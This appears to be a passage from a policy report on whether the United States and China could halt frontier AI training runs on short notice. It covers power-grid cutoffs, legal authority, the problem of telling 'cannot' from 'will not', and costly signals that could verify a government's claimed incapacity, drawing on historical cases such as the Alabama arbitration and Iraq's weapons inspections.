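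On June 16 the Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene and to dismiss the suit. *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) explains that this was unusual because the department normally blocks such a suit by saying that the government is already pursuing the violation, and here it was not pursuing xAI. The department argued instead that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security, because the military relies on xAI's model Grok. Coleman doubts that the Clean Air Act gives the department so much discretion, and the dispute was unresolved when he wrote in late July.

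The case shows that an environmental suit could in principle cut a data center's power, and that the administration was willing to go to court to prevent that. If a president later tried to cut off the same site, xAI's lawyers would quote the government's own filing. But the department also claims that it can choose when to enforce the Act, which would let it ignore the turbines at a cooperative lab and prosecute a lab that refused to pause. The threat of prosecution might pressure a lab to pause, but a court case would take far longer than 72 hours.

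### What else would go dark

A utility can usually disconnect a whole site but can't cut power to only some of the computers inside. At a campus that one lab uses exclusively, disconnection would stop training and any services running there for customers. At a shared data center or a large cloud site, it could also take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. To shut off only the lab's computers, the building's operator would have to turn off particular rows of machines, so the government would again depend on the cloud provider.

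An abrupt power cut erases the training work done since the last saved copy, and the sudden loss of power and cooling can damage equipment. It can also disturb the grid. Hoplamazian reports that in the summer of 2026, a group of data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power, which removed about 3 percent of demand and changed the grid's frequency. The voltage disturbances reached Chicago. Officials could avoid most of these problems by reducing each site's supply over several hours, which the test order's deadline allows. But a lab that knew the cut was coming could use those hours to copy a half-trained model to another site.

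A utility could instead cap each site's power. Under a cap of about 20 megawatts, close to the threshold in the construction moratorium bill, almost no single site using H100s could complete 10^26 operations within six months. More efficient chips would require a lower cap, and a lab could still split a training run among sites. The cap would also severely limit how many customers a large site could serve.

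The great advantage of targeting electricity is that a big data center can't easily hide how much it uses. The utility's meter records it, and satellites can detect the heat from cooling equipment. Sensors near transmission lines can also help, and the energy data company Genscape used them to estimate the output of power plants. If a site draws no power, that is strong evidence that training has stopped there, but continued power use is only weak evidence that training continues, since the site may only be running existing models for customers.

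### China's state-owned grid

Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of China's electricity, and the Communist Party chooses their leaders. The government could therefore order a cutoff without having to persuade dozens of private utilities or worrying that a court would block it.

Chinese officials have also cut off whole industries at short notice. On August 14, 2022, during a drought that had drained its hydropower reservoirs, Sichuan province told factories in 19 of its 21 cities to stop production from the next day. The order was supposed to last six days, but the province extended it to August 25. It covered far more businesses than an AI halt would and took effect well within 72 hours. However, Sichuan had a real power shortage, and local officials had strong reasons to want electricity restored to homes.

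A cutoff would be harder to carry out against a lab with local protectors or off-grid power, as the bitcoin mining ban showed. Some Chinese industrial companies run their own power plants, and a 2025 policy lets wind and solar farms supply a single customer over a private line. As more data centers use such lines, State Grid will learn less from its meters.

State ownership of the grid helps Beijing check its own labs but does little to help other governments verify a shutdown. The American government publishes electricity demand by region every hour, so outsiders would have a good chance of noticing if several gigawatts of data centers lost power. China publishes national consumption monthly. Beijing could give Washington the meter readings, but they would come from a company the Chinese government controls. An American power cutoff would be harder to order than a Chinese one but easier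 for the other side to confirm.

### The test order and the power supply

In the United States, utilities could disconnect the known sites within 72 hours if they had valid orders, but existing electricity law would support those orders only during a shortage or an attack on the grid. Even then, cutting the power would stop far more than the test order requires, while some of the largest runs continued on turbine power. A secret 22-megawatt cluster might go unnoticed among the country's more than 4,200 data centers because its meter readings would look much like those of its neighbors.

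Congress could make power cuts more useful by letting a court order a utility to disconnect a data center that had defied a halt imposed under another law. The lab would first have a chance to stop the training itself and keep its customers online. The government would need to cut power only if the lab refused, and it could arrange in advance for hospitals and banks that use the data center to move their computing elsewhere.

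## Telling "cannot" from "will not"

American officials could truthfully tell Beijing that no existing law clearly lets them stop a training run, and Chinese officials could truthfully tell Washington that they might miss a run that a city government was hiding. But either government could also give its explanation simply because it did not want a halt.

### Four meanings of "we cannot stop them"

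| What the government means | Example | Is it incapacity? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | A president wants to stop all large training runs, but no statute lets him | Yes, until the law changes |
| No practical capacity | Beijing orders a halt but can't find a hidden run | Yes |
| No political majority | Congress could pass a halt law but votes it down | For the president, but not for the country |
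| A price it refuses to pay | Treasury Secretary Bessent says America can't pause because China won't | No |

A government that lacks the legal authority or practical capacity to halt its labs cannot do so, even if it badly wants to. Refusing to halt them because of the losses it would bring is a choice. Those losses may be so large that almost any government would refuse, but officials could change their minds if the danger grew or if another country offered to share the losses.

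A lack of votes is harder to classify as "cannot" or "will not." Suppose a president sends Congress a bill to halt training and loses the vote. He can't make senators support it, and most bills need 60 of them. For a Chinese official who only wants to know whether American labs will stop, Congress's refusal is as much of an obstacle as a constitutional ban on halting them would be.

But Congress is part of the American state. If its refusal counted as incapacity, a democracy could call anything its voters disliked impossible. Even the Senate's 60-vote requirement is a choice, since a simple majority of senators can change it. So when Congress refuses, the United States is probably best described as unwilling to halt its labs, even if the president is unable to do it alone. A president can claim to be unable only if he has really tried to get the bill passed. If he would veto it, he is part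 of the reason it can't pass.

Whether a missing statute means "cannot" or "will not" also depends on how long Congress has had to pass it. Congress can't realistically write and pass a law within the test order's 72 hours, so during those hours it means "cannot". If the statute is still missing after two years of warnings, the main reason is a lack of votes.

Xi Jinping could hardly blame his legislature, which almost never rejects what the party leadership proposes.

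### Why leaders exaggerate their limits

A government may gain from looking weak. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that in a negotiation "weakness is often strength." He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

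Governments can bind themselves in a similar way. In Schelling's example, an American administration negotiates under legal limits that Congress won't meet in time to change, so its foreign partners can see that it has no room to concede. A president might tell Beijing that American law lets him stop labs from releasing models but not from training them, and that China must accept this or get nothing.

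The buyer who makes the bet really can't pay more, while one who only pretends to have made it is bluffing. A government could likewise feign incapacity by denying a power it has, or it could give up a power and then truthfully deny having it. In 2025 Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring labs to report their largest training runs. If he told Beijing that his officials don't know who is training what, he might be telling the truth, partly because he ended that requirement.

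*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who must accept the result. A leader's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the range of deals that people at home would accept. A small win-set makes agreement less likely but can get the leader better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, for example, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

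Leaders therefore have a reason to make their win-sets look smaller than they are. They usually know their domestic politics better than foreigners do, so it is hard for foreigners to tell when they are doing this. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which people at home keep him from carrying it out. He warned that a negotiator might disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one.

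Leaders also pretend to be more reluctant than they are. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate his country's economy and acted as if the other governments had forced him. He privately favored the policy, and foreign pressure helped him get it past opponents at home. A president who privately wanted to slow AI down might welcome Chinese pressure for the same reason.

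But pleading weakness can backfire. If the United States wants China to halt too, it has to convince China that it can carry out its own half of the deal. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter persuaded Schmidt that he couldn't lift controls on American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. A president negotiating over AI would also want the other side to believe him both when he says he can't do something and when he says he can.

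Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship would have more trouble than those from a democracy convincing others that domestic pressure ruled out a deal. That makes it harder for Xi to claim that domestic politics limit what he can do. He could more believably claim practical limits, because local officials have long hidden things from Beijing.

### "We lack the power, so we cannot be blamed"

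A government could use its incapacity as an excuse as well as a bargaining tactic. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Our law gives us no power to stop these companies.
2. We could not have obtained that power in time.
3. We did not create the gap ourselves.
4. A state is to blame only for what it could have prevented.

If all four premises are true, the government is not to blame. For the United States, the first is probably true of training, but the June shutdown of Anthropic's models makes it hard to believe for releases. The second has become weaker with each month since senators introduced a bill on testing advanced models in September 2025. The third is doubtful because the reporting rule was rescinded.

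It is unclear who "a state" is in the fourth premise, though the premise sounds fair. An official who obeys the law can't stop a company without legal authority, but the state makes the laws and could have given the official that authority. An international tribunal considered this problem in 1872.

### The *Alabama* arbitration

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy bought warships from private shipbuilders in neutral Britain. Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 banned equipping ships for a foreign war. Shipbuilders thought they could obey it by building a ship in Britain and having someone else arm it abroad.

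In the summer of 1862, American diplomats warned the British government about a ship, known only as number 290, under construction near Liverpool. The papers sat for days with a government lawyer who had suffered a mental breakdown. The ship left on July 29, before officials could carry out an order to detain it. It took on its guns near the Azores, became the *Alabama*, and reportedly captured about 70 American vessels.

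In 1871 the two countries agreed to submit the dispute to five arbitrators. Their treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence," meaning reasonable care and effort, to keep anyone from fitting out such a ship in its territory. Britain argued that its officials had done what British law allowed. In their decision, *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), the arbitrators rejected "the plea of insufficiency of the legal means of action." All five, including the British member, Sir Alexander Cockburn, found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*, although Cockburn refused to sign the award. Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold.

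Four of the five arbitrators also held Britain responsible for another Confederate ship, the *Florida*, even though a British colonial court in Nassau had released it after officials seized it. By that reasoning, if the United States promised China a halt in a binding treaty and an American judge then blocked the halt, the United States would still have broken its promise. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) similarly bars a country from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

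No treaty requires Washington or Beijing to stop a training run, and the award does not show that either has a duty to halt its labs today. The arbitrators applied rules that Britain and the United States had accepted in the 1871 treaty, in which Britain insisted that those rules were not yet law when the ships were built.

The arbitrators also did not expect Britain to stop every ship. They unanimously cleared it of responsibility for five, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*. They also cleared it over the early career of the *Shenandoah*, which had left London as a merchant ship and become a warship near Madeira. They blamed Britain only for what happened once that ship reached Melbourne, where it secretly recruited more men. The tribunal thus rejected a lack of legal authority as an excuse but left some room for a lack of practical capacity. A government that searched hard for secret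 training runs and missed a well-hidden one would have a much better defense than one that never looked. But the arbitrators expected diligence "in exact proportion to the risks," so a government that believed AI could cause a catastrophe would have to search very hard.

The arbitrators did not find that Britain had lied about its powers, and they didn't need to, since the excuse failed even if it was true. Britain's later behavior is better evidence of what it could have done. In 1863 Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London and later one of the five arbitrators, warned of war. The government then used the same 1819 law to detain two armored warships at the yard that had built the *Alabama*, and it later bought them for the Royal Navy. Britain had therefore found a way to act when the alternative might be war. When it wanted the power it had been missing, Parliament passed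 a stronger law in 1870.

### Fentanyl chemicals and ransomware gangs

In two modern cases, a government acted against private offenders when relations with Washington were good or when it wanted something, and did much less at other times.

Chinese companies used to ship fentanyl, an opioid, directly to American buyers. In December 2018, as part of a trade truce, Xi promised Trump that China would control the whole family of fentanyl drugs, and it did so the following May. The direct shipments fell sharply. Chinese sellers then supplied ingredients to Mexican gangs, and Beijing argued that it could not treat every legal chemical with ordinary uses as a drug.

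In August 2022, Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed cooperation after Xi met President Biden in California in November 2023, and it imposed controls on three more fentanyl ingredients in September 2024. In October 2025, Trump agreed to halve a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl. Within two weeks, Beijing restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. Counternarcotics was still on the agenda when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

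Beijing offered to control these chemicals in exchange for a lower tariff, which it could not have done if it had been unable to control them. But its excuse was partly true. China has a huge chemical industry, and when officials restrict one ingredient, sellers can switch to another. Diplomacy affected how hard Beijing tried, but the size of the industry limited what it could achieve.

The other case concerns Russian ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment to release them. Some of their programs check whether a computer uses Russian and leave it alone if it does. The gangs apparently expect the police to ignore them as long as they don't harm Russians.

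In May 2021, an attack by one of these gangs shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast. Biden pressed President Vladimir Putin to act, at a summit in June and by phone in July. In January 2022, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Russia's security service announced that, at Washington's request, it had searched 25 addresses and detained 14 members of a gang called REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. In 2025 a Russian court convicted four of the men but released them because they had already served their sentences in detention.

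The raids are strong evidence that Russia could find at least one ransomware gang when it wanted to. The mild outcome is weaker evidence of unwillingness, because Moscow complained that Washington had stopped working with it on cybercrime, and prosecutors may have lacked American evidence. Frontier AI labs are much easier to find than ransomware gangs, so a government that claimed it couldn't find its main labs would be much less believable than Russia was.

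### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On September 13, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

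Xi visited Washington later that month. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By China's account, summarized by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI.

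As the summit ended, Trump rejected a joint AI effort with Beijing. He told reporters that America was far ahead and that he would "rather not integrate," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Trump sounded more flexible in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On November 19 in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

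The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would not affect a training run at a private lab, even if both sides kept it.

In these remarks, Trump said that he could put up guardrails and that he would not allow robust regulation. He did not say that American law prevents him from acting. He was speaking loosely, and "guardrails" could mean almost anything, so the remarks are poor evidence that he could lawfully stop training. But if he later told Beijing that he would like to stop it and couldn't, Chinese diplomats could quote these remarks to challenge him.

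China's phrase "always under human control" is vague too. It refers to people controlling machines and does not promise that the state will restrain companies. But a government can hardly keep AI under human control if it can't control the companies that build it, so Beijing would find it awkward to repeat the phrase and then say it couldn't stop DeepSeek.

### The price of a halt

Trump's main objection is that a halt could make America lose its lead over China. A halt could also hurt the economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, that is about $90 billion or $180 billion. American output fell by about 9 percent in the first half of 2020, partly because governments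 closed businesses to slow the pandemic. A government that thought AI was as dangerous as a pandemic could afford to lose the gains Furman estimated.

Furman's figures aren't an estimate of what a training halt would cost. The cost could be lower, because construction could continue and labs could keep selling their existing models. It could also be much higher if investors panicked and share prices fell by more than the AI boom had raised them.

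Anthropic's finances show why investors might panic. The company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs to grow very fast to meet them, and investors might doubt that it could if it had to stop improving its models for six months. A halt would not make the whole $895 billion a loss, however, because the spending is spread over years and Anthropic could still use much of the computing to serve customers.

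This price makes a government less willing to order a halt without reducing its ability to do so. But the companies that expect money from Anthropic would have a strong reason to lobby Congress against a halt law. Their lobbying could help deny the law a majority, and a president could then present the lack of votes as beyond his control.

### Three tests for an outsider

**Has the government done something similar when it wanted to?** Britain's excuse looked much weaker after it detained the two warships in 1863. The June 2026 shutdown similarly makes it hard for Washington to say that it can't stop a release. But the comparison has to be close, and the shutdown only switched off a product. No American government has stopped a frontier lab's private research, so this test doesn't rule out Washington's claim that it lacks authority over training.

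China's past crackdowns make it hard to believe that Beijing couldn't stop a well-known lab. But many bitcoin mines survived China's national ban, so a claim that Beijing couldn't find every secret training run would be plausible.

**Does the government enforce only against companies it dislikes?** If so, it probably has the power and chooses when to use it. The evidence on the Trump administration is mixed. It took Anthropic's models off the market and labeled the company a supply chain risk, but went to court to protect xAI's gas turbines from an environmental suit, which looks like favoritism. However, it also got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's shutdown followed a report of a specific flaw. In China, officials moved against Ant days after its founder criticized regulators, but the bans on tutoring and bitcoin mining covered whole industries.

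This test has a weakness. A government may act against only one company because it has enough lawyers and inspectors for one lab but not for ten at once.

**Has the government sought the power it says it lacks?** Britain did in 1870. Trump has opposed robust regulation, although he could probably find support for a new law in both parties. Giella describes another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency develop standards for tracking AI agents and letting people revoke their access. She also quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose poll found that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. The group's poll may overstate support, and voters who like "AI safety" might still oppose a six-month halt. But a president who wanted the power to order a halt would at least have asked Congress for it. The American government does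 lack authority over training, and the administration seems content with that.

The same test is less useful for China, where leaders can direct companies without a new statute. Beijing lacks a reliable way to find hidden training runs, so outsiders should ask whether it is training inspectors and collecting records of what large computing clusters are used for. The export register it set up in October 2026 doesn't cover domestic training. If Beijing said it couldn't find hidden runs but had made no effort to look, its excuse would be closer to Britain's failed defense over the *Alabama* than to Britain's successful one over the early part of the *Shenandoah*'s voyage.

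## Signals that could prove a government is unable

A government's record is useful evidence of whether it can halt its labs, but the record will often be thin because no government has yet tried to stop frontier training. A government that is unable to halt its labs could try to prove it by doing something that would be too damaging for a government that was lying about being unable. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

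### Spence's job applicants

An employer can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be good. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could sort applicants even if it taught them nothing useful. In its example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Each unit of education takes money and effort equivalent to 1 for the less productive worker, but only 0.5 for the more productive one.

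Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It would cost the less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the raise, but it costs the more productive worker only 0.75. Only productive workers get the education, so the employer's rule is right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

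Education is informative here because it is harder for one kind of worker to get than for the other. Spence points out that if it were equally hard for both, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and indices

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways national leaders can send costly signals. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they don't keep their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking.

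A government that wanted to prove it couldn't stop its labs could sink a cost by giving up its own use of their models. Or it could tie its hands by agreeing to pay a large penalty if anyone later showed that it could have stopped the labs.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added installment costs, which a government commits to pay in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can later recover. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when it was low. A government could create a reducible cost by depositing money with a neutral party, which would return it if no evidence of a lie turned up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) suggests similar deposits for the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use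 powerful AI to destroy them.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had already distinguished signals from indices in a 1970 book. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that a government can send a signal "on the cheap," whereas an index is too hard to fake or too much a part of the government's nature. Spence borrowed both terms but used "index" more strictly, for traits such as age that people can't choose to change.

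An official can say the labs are out of control whether or not it is true, so the statement is weak evidence. A court ruling against a halt is harder to fake, at least where judges are independent. If a US president ordered a halt, sent good lawyers to defend it, appealed and still lost, Beijing would have strong evidence that he lacked the legal authority. Even if he had wanted to lose, he would have had to risk the courts upholding the order. Beijing couldn't offer the same evidence, because its courts aren't independent.

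### When a signal separates the honest from the pretenders

A signal separates governments that are truly unable to halt their labs from those that are pretending if only the unable ones would gain more from being believed than they lose by sending it. The gain might be that a rival lifts its sanctions, or offers help instead of making threats.

Suppose a government gains 10 if a rival believes it is unable to halt its labs, whether or not that is true. If an unable government loses 2 by sending a signal and a pretender loses 12, the unable government sends it for a net gain of 8. The pretender would end up 2 worse off, so it doesn't send the signal, and the rival can believe any government that does. If the losses are 2 and 6, the pretender also sends the signal, for a net gain of 4. The rival then learns nothing from the signal, even though the pretender lost three times as much by sending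 it as the unable government did.

Being believed may also be worth more to a pretender than to a government that is truly unable. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from seeming peaceful, because it avoids an attack now and can still dominate its rivals later, so it will always be willing to copy a sunk cost. A government that feigned incapacity could likewise escape punishment and keep its labs training, perhaps while its rival paused. If that were worth 15 to the pretender, it would accept the cost of 12 and the signal would fail.

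The signal has to cost a government more if it is lying. Raising the cost for everyone wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest government won't pay more than 10. A penalty for lying would work, because an honest government would expect never to pay it. If a pretender gains 10 from being believed and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 40 to deter it. But both governments would have to accept someone's authority to decide that a lie had occurred and collect the money, and no one has that authority over Washington and Beijing.

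### Signals that some pretenders copy

Most real signals only partly distinguish governments that are unable to stop their labs from those that are pretending. Suppose a government says it cannot stop its labs, and a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this is true. Suppose also that 80 percent of unable governments would send a certain signal, and so would 20 percent of pretenders.

Out of 100 governments claiming to be unable, 30 would be telling the truth, and 24 of those would send the signal. The other 70 would be pretending, and 14 of those would send it. So 24 of the 38 governments that sent the signal, or about 63 percent, would be telling the truth. The signal more than doubles the rival's belief in the claim, from 30 percent, but the rival still has more than a one-in-three chance of being fooled.

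A second signal with the same rates would raise the figure to about 87 percent if the two were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a government that has faked one signal is likely to fake another.

If the government sends no signal, the rival should become more suspicious, because only 6 of the 62 silent governments (about 10 percent) would be unable to halt their labs. But a government may stay silent for other reasons. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that states often avoid tying their hands because they want to keep their options open.

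*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) recounts how American officials in 1950 saw few signs that China was preparing for war in Korea and concluded that it probably wouldn't fight. In late November they estimated that there were no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops in North Korea, when China had secretly moved in more than 300,000. Slantchev's mathematical model shows that a strong state might choose to look weak because, although it gets a worse deal in negotiations, it can surprise its opponent if the talks fail. So if American officials saw no sign that Beijing could track training runs, they would be unwise to conclude that it couldn't.

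### Six signals, from easiest to hardest to copy

| Signal | Cost to a truly unable government | Cost to a pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Ending state contracts with defiant labs | Usually small | Usually small |
| Publishing an inventory of data centers | Some secrecy | Small, if it can leave sites out |
| Asking the legislature for the power | Political effort | Small, if the bill is sure to fail |
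| Giving up the state's own use of the labs' models | Large | Large, unless it uses them secretly |
| Admitting inspectors | Some secrecy | Exposure, if inspectors can go anywhere |
| Consenting to foreign enforcement | Some sovereignty | The training runs it wanted to keep |

**Ending contracts** is the easiest signal to copy. President Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026 over an unrelated dispute, and they could still buy models from its competitors. The contracts are also small for the labs. Patell and Guest mention military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI capped at $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The signal would be stronger if the government dropped every frontier lab at once.

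**A published inventory** of data centers would expose some commercial and military secrets. A government pretending to be unable to halt its labs could avoid most of that exposure by omitting the sites it cared about. An honest government might also publish an incomplete list, because it might not know where all the computers were. Outsiders could check the list against satellite images and chip sales, but Patell and Guest warn that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

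A government with a complete inventory of its large clusters could still say that it had no legal authority to close them, but not that it couldn't find them. In 2023, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed a more durable version of this inventory, using tools that account for the AI chips in data centers. CSET counts these tools as an installment cost because a government would have to keep paying for them. Years of false accounts would also be harder to keep consistent than one false list.

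**Asking the legislature for the power** is stronger evidence that a government is unable to act when the bill is likely to pass. A government that is only pretending to be unable can safely ask for a law that it expects to fail. Suppose the pretender hopes to gain 10, but would lose 12 if the bill passed and took away its excuse. If the bill has a 10 percent chance of passing, the expected loss from asking is only 1.2. If it has a 90 percent chance, the expected loss is 10.8, which is more than the pretender hopes to gain.

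A president could therefore make his request more believable by helping it pass, for example by promising to sign the bill and lobbying senators in his own party. Faking a request to the new Democratic Congress would be riskier for Trump than faking one in 2026. A request from Beijing for a new law would prove little, because Beijing's best excuse is that it can't find hidden training runs, and the law wouldn't show whether that was true.

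**Giving up the state's own use** of the labs' models would hurt a government that was only pretending it couldn't halt its labs, if it was protecting them for military reasons. The American military relies on xAI's Grok, for example, according to the Justice Department. But an honest government would lose the same tools, and might decide that being believed wasn't worth the loss. A pretender could also use the models secretly, or give them up for six months and then return to better ones. A pretender protecting the labs for economic growth would lose very little.

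Inspectors would see any government's secrets, but only a lying government would risk being caught. For example, if officials said they had no way to learn about training runs, inspectors might find reports of those runs in government files. The inspectors would need access to government offices and to unlisted sites at short notice, because a government could easily fake a tour of sites it had chosen.

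Admitting inspectors also requires some of the power the government says it lacks. An American president generally couldn't send inspectors into a private data center without the company's consent, a warrant or a new law. Beijing could order its main labs to let inspectors in, but if the labs obeyed, that would show Beijing controlled them.

**Consenting to foreign enforcement** is the hardest signal to fake, because a government that was only pretending to be unable to halt its labs would be helping to stop the training runs it wanted to protect. The more it valued those runs, the more it would lose by consenting. The signal therefore works even if a pretender gains more from being believed than an honest government does.

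Asking other governments to help enforce a halt is a useful signal only if they can stop something that matters. An American president could ask allies to stop supplying chips to any lab that defied him, but the lab could keep using the chips it had. Beijing has a better opportunity because some Chinese labs rent computers abroad. It could tell Washington, Malaysia and Indonesia in writing that it wanted data centers there to disconnect Chinese labs during a halt. Beijing would lose little by doing this if it sincerely wanted those training runs to stop. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let foreign agents shut down a data center on its soil.

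### Somalia invites foreign navies

Somalia's transitional government gave that kind of consent in 2008. Pirates were attacking cargo ships off its coast, including ships carrying food aid, and it couldn't patrol its own waters. In a letter of February 27, it consented to urgent foreign help. On June 2 the UN Security Council unanimously let cooperating countries enter Somali waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against pirates, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia’s Coast* (2008).

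Somalia's government wrote again in September and in November, when it asked for an extension (UN Security Council, *UN Resolution 1846 on maritime piracy Somalia*, 2008). The Council then extended the powers for 12 months (United Nations, *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use ‘All Necessary Means’*, 2008).

The Somali government gave up relatively little by consenting to foreign warships in its waters, because it didn't control those waters anyway. A government that had a working coast guard and was secretly protecting the pirates would have had much more to lose, because it would have given up real control and the warships might have ended the piracy.

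The terms gave an honest government even less to lose by consenting. Somalia had to name the cooperating countries to the UN in advance, and the Council expected to renew the powers only if Somalia asked. The resolution applied to Somalia alone and said that it set no precedent in customary international law, which Indonesia in particular had wanted. These limits protected Somalia's sovereignty while giving pirates little protection. A government asking for help with its AI labs could set similar limits on which countries may act, where and for how long.

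Somalia's consent is better evidence of what a government sacrifices by sending such a signal than of whether the signal persuades anyone, because everyone already knew that Somalia's government was weak. That government also depended on foreign support, so it may have agreed partly to please its backers. The United States and China would find consent much harder, since each has far more control to give up and far more pride.

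### Iraq's missing proof

Iraq had the opposite problem, because it had to convince governments that did not believe it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, and said economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, describes how he secretly destroyed his weapons and many of the records that could have proved it. Iraq then told inspectors only what it thought they already knew.

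In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew many of the secrets of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials quickly locked the documents they had been hiding in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The handover convinced Western governments that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught. Years later, the CIA concluded that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean.

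Iraq also came to expect no reward for being believed. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the UN should lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. If a government expects the same punishment whether or not anyone believes it, being believed is worth close to 0 instead of 10, and it has no reason to give up even 2 to send a signal. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998. Saddam told his advisers that year, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He let inspectors back in after a new UN resolution in November 2002, but the chapter argues that by then nothing he did could have prevented the American invasion.

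*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) emphasizes that Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to a Belfer Center seminar summary also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Some feared that even an authorized disclosure would anger him. A Chinese mayor who had let a lab hide a training run might be just as evasive with inspectors, and Washington could easily assume that the mayor was following orders from Beijing.

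Even good evidence may not convince a suspicious government. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' biases and their organizations' interests affect which signals they believe. A president and an intelligence agency might therefore draw different conclusions from the same inspection.

A lack of legal authority is easier to prove than a lack of weapons, because anyone can read American statutes and court rulings. A government that says it can't find secret training runs is closer to the position of Iraq, which had to prove it had no hidden weapons. The government has to show that it isn't hiding a list of those runs, and Patell and Guest note that negative claims about AI are very hard to verify. Saved copies of its orders to the labs, their replies and the reports of failed searches would help. Iraq burned its equivalent records and couldn't recreate them when it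 needed them.

### Weakness, secrecy and promises no one can keep

A government that proves it can't control its labs may invite coercion. If Washington convinced Beijing of this, Beijing might hack or sabotage the labs itself, and an inventory would help it choose targets. According to some accounts of Iraq, the UN's demand for lists of former weapons facilities carried the same risk, because the lists could double as target lists for air strikes. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the popular explanation that Saddam was evasive because he wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous.

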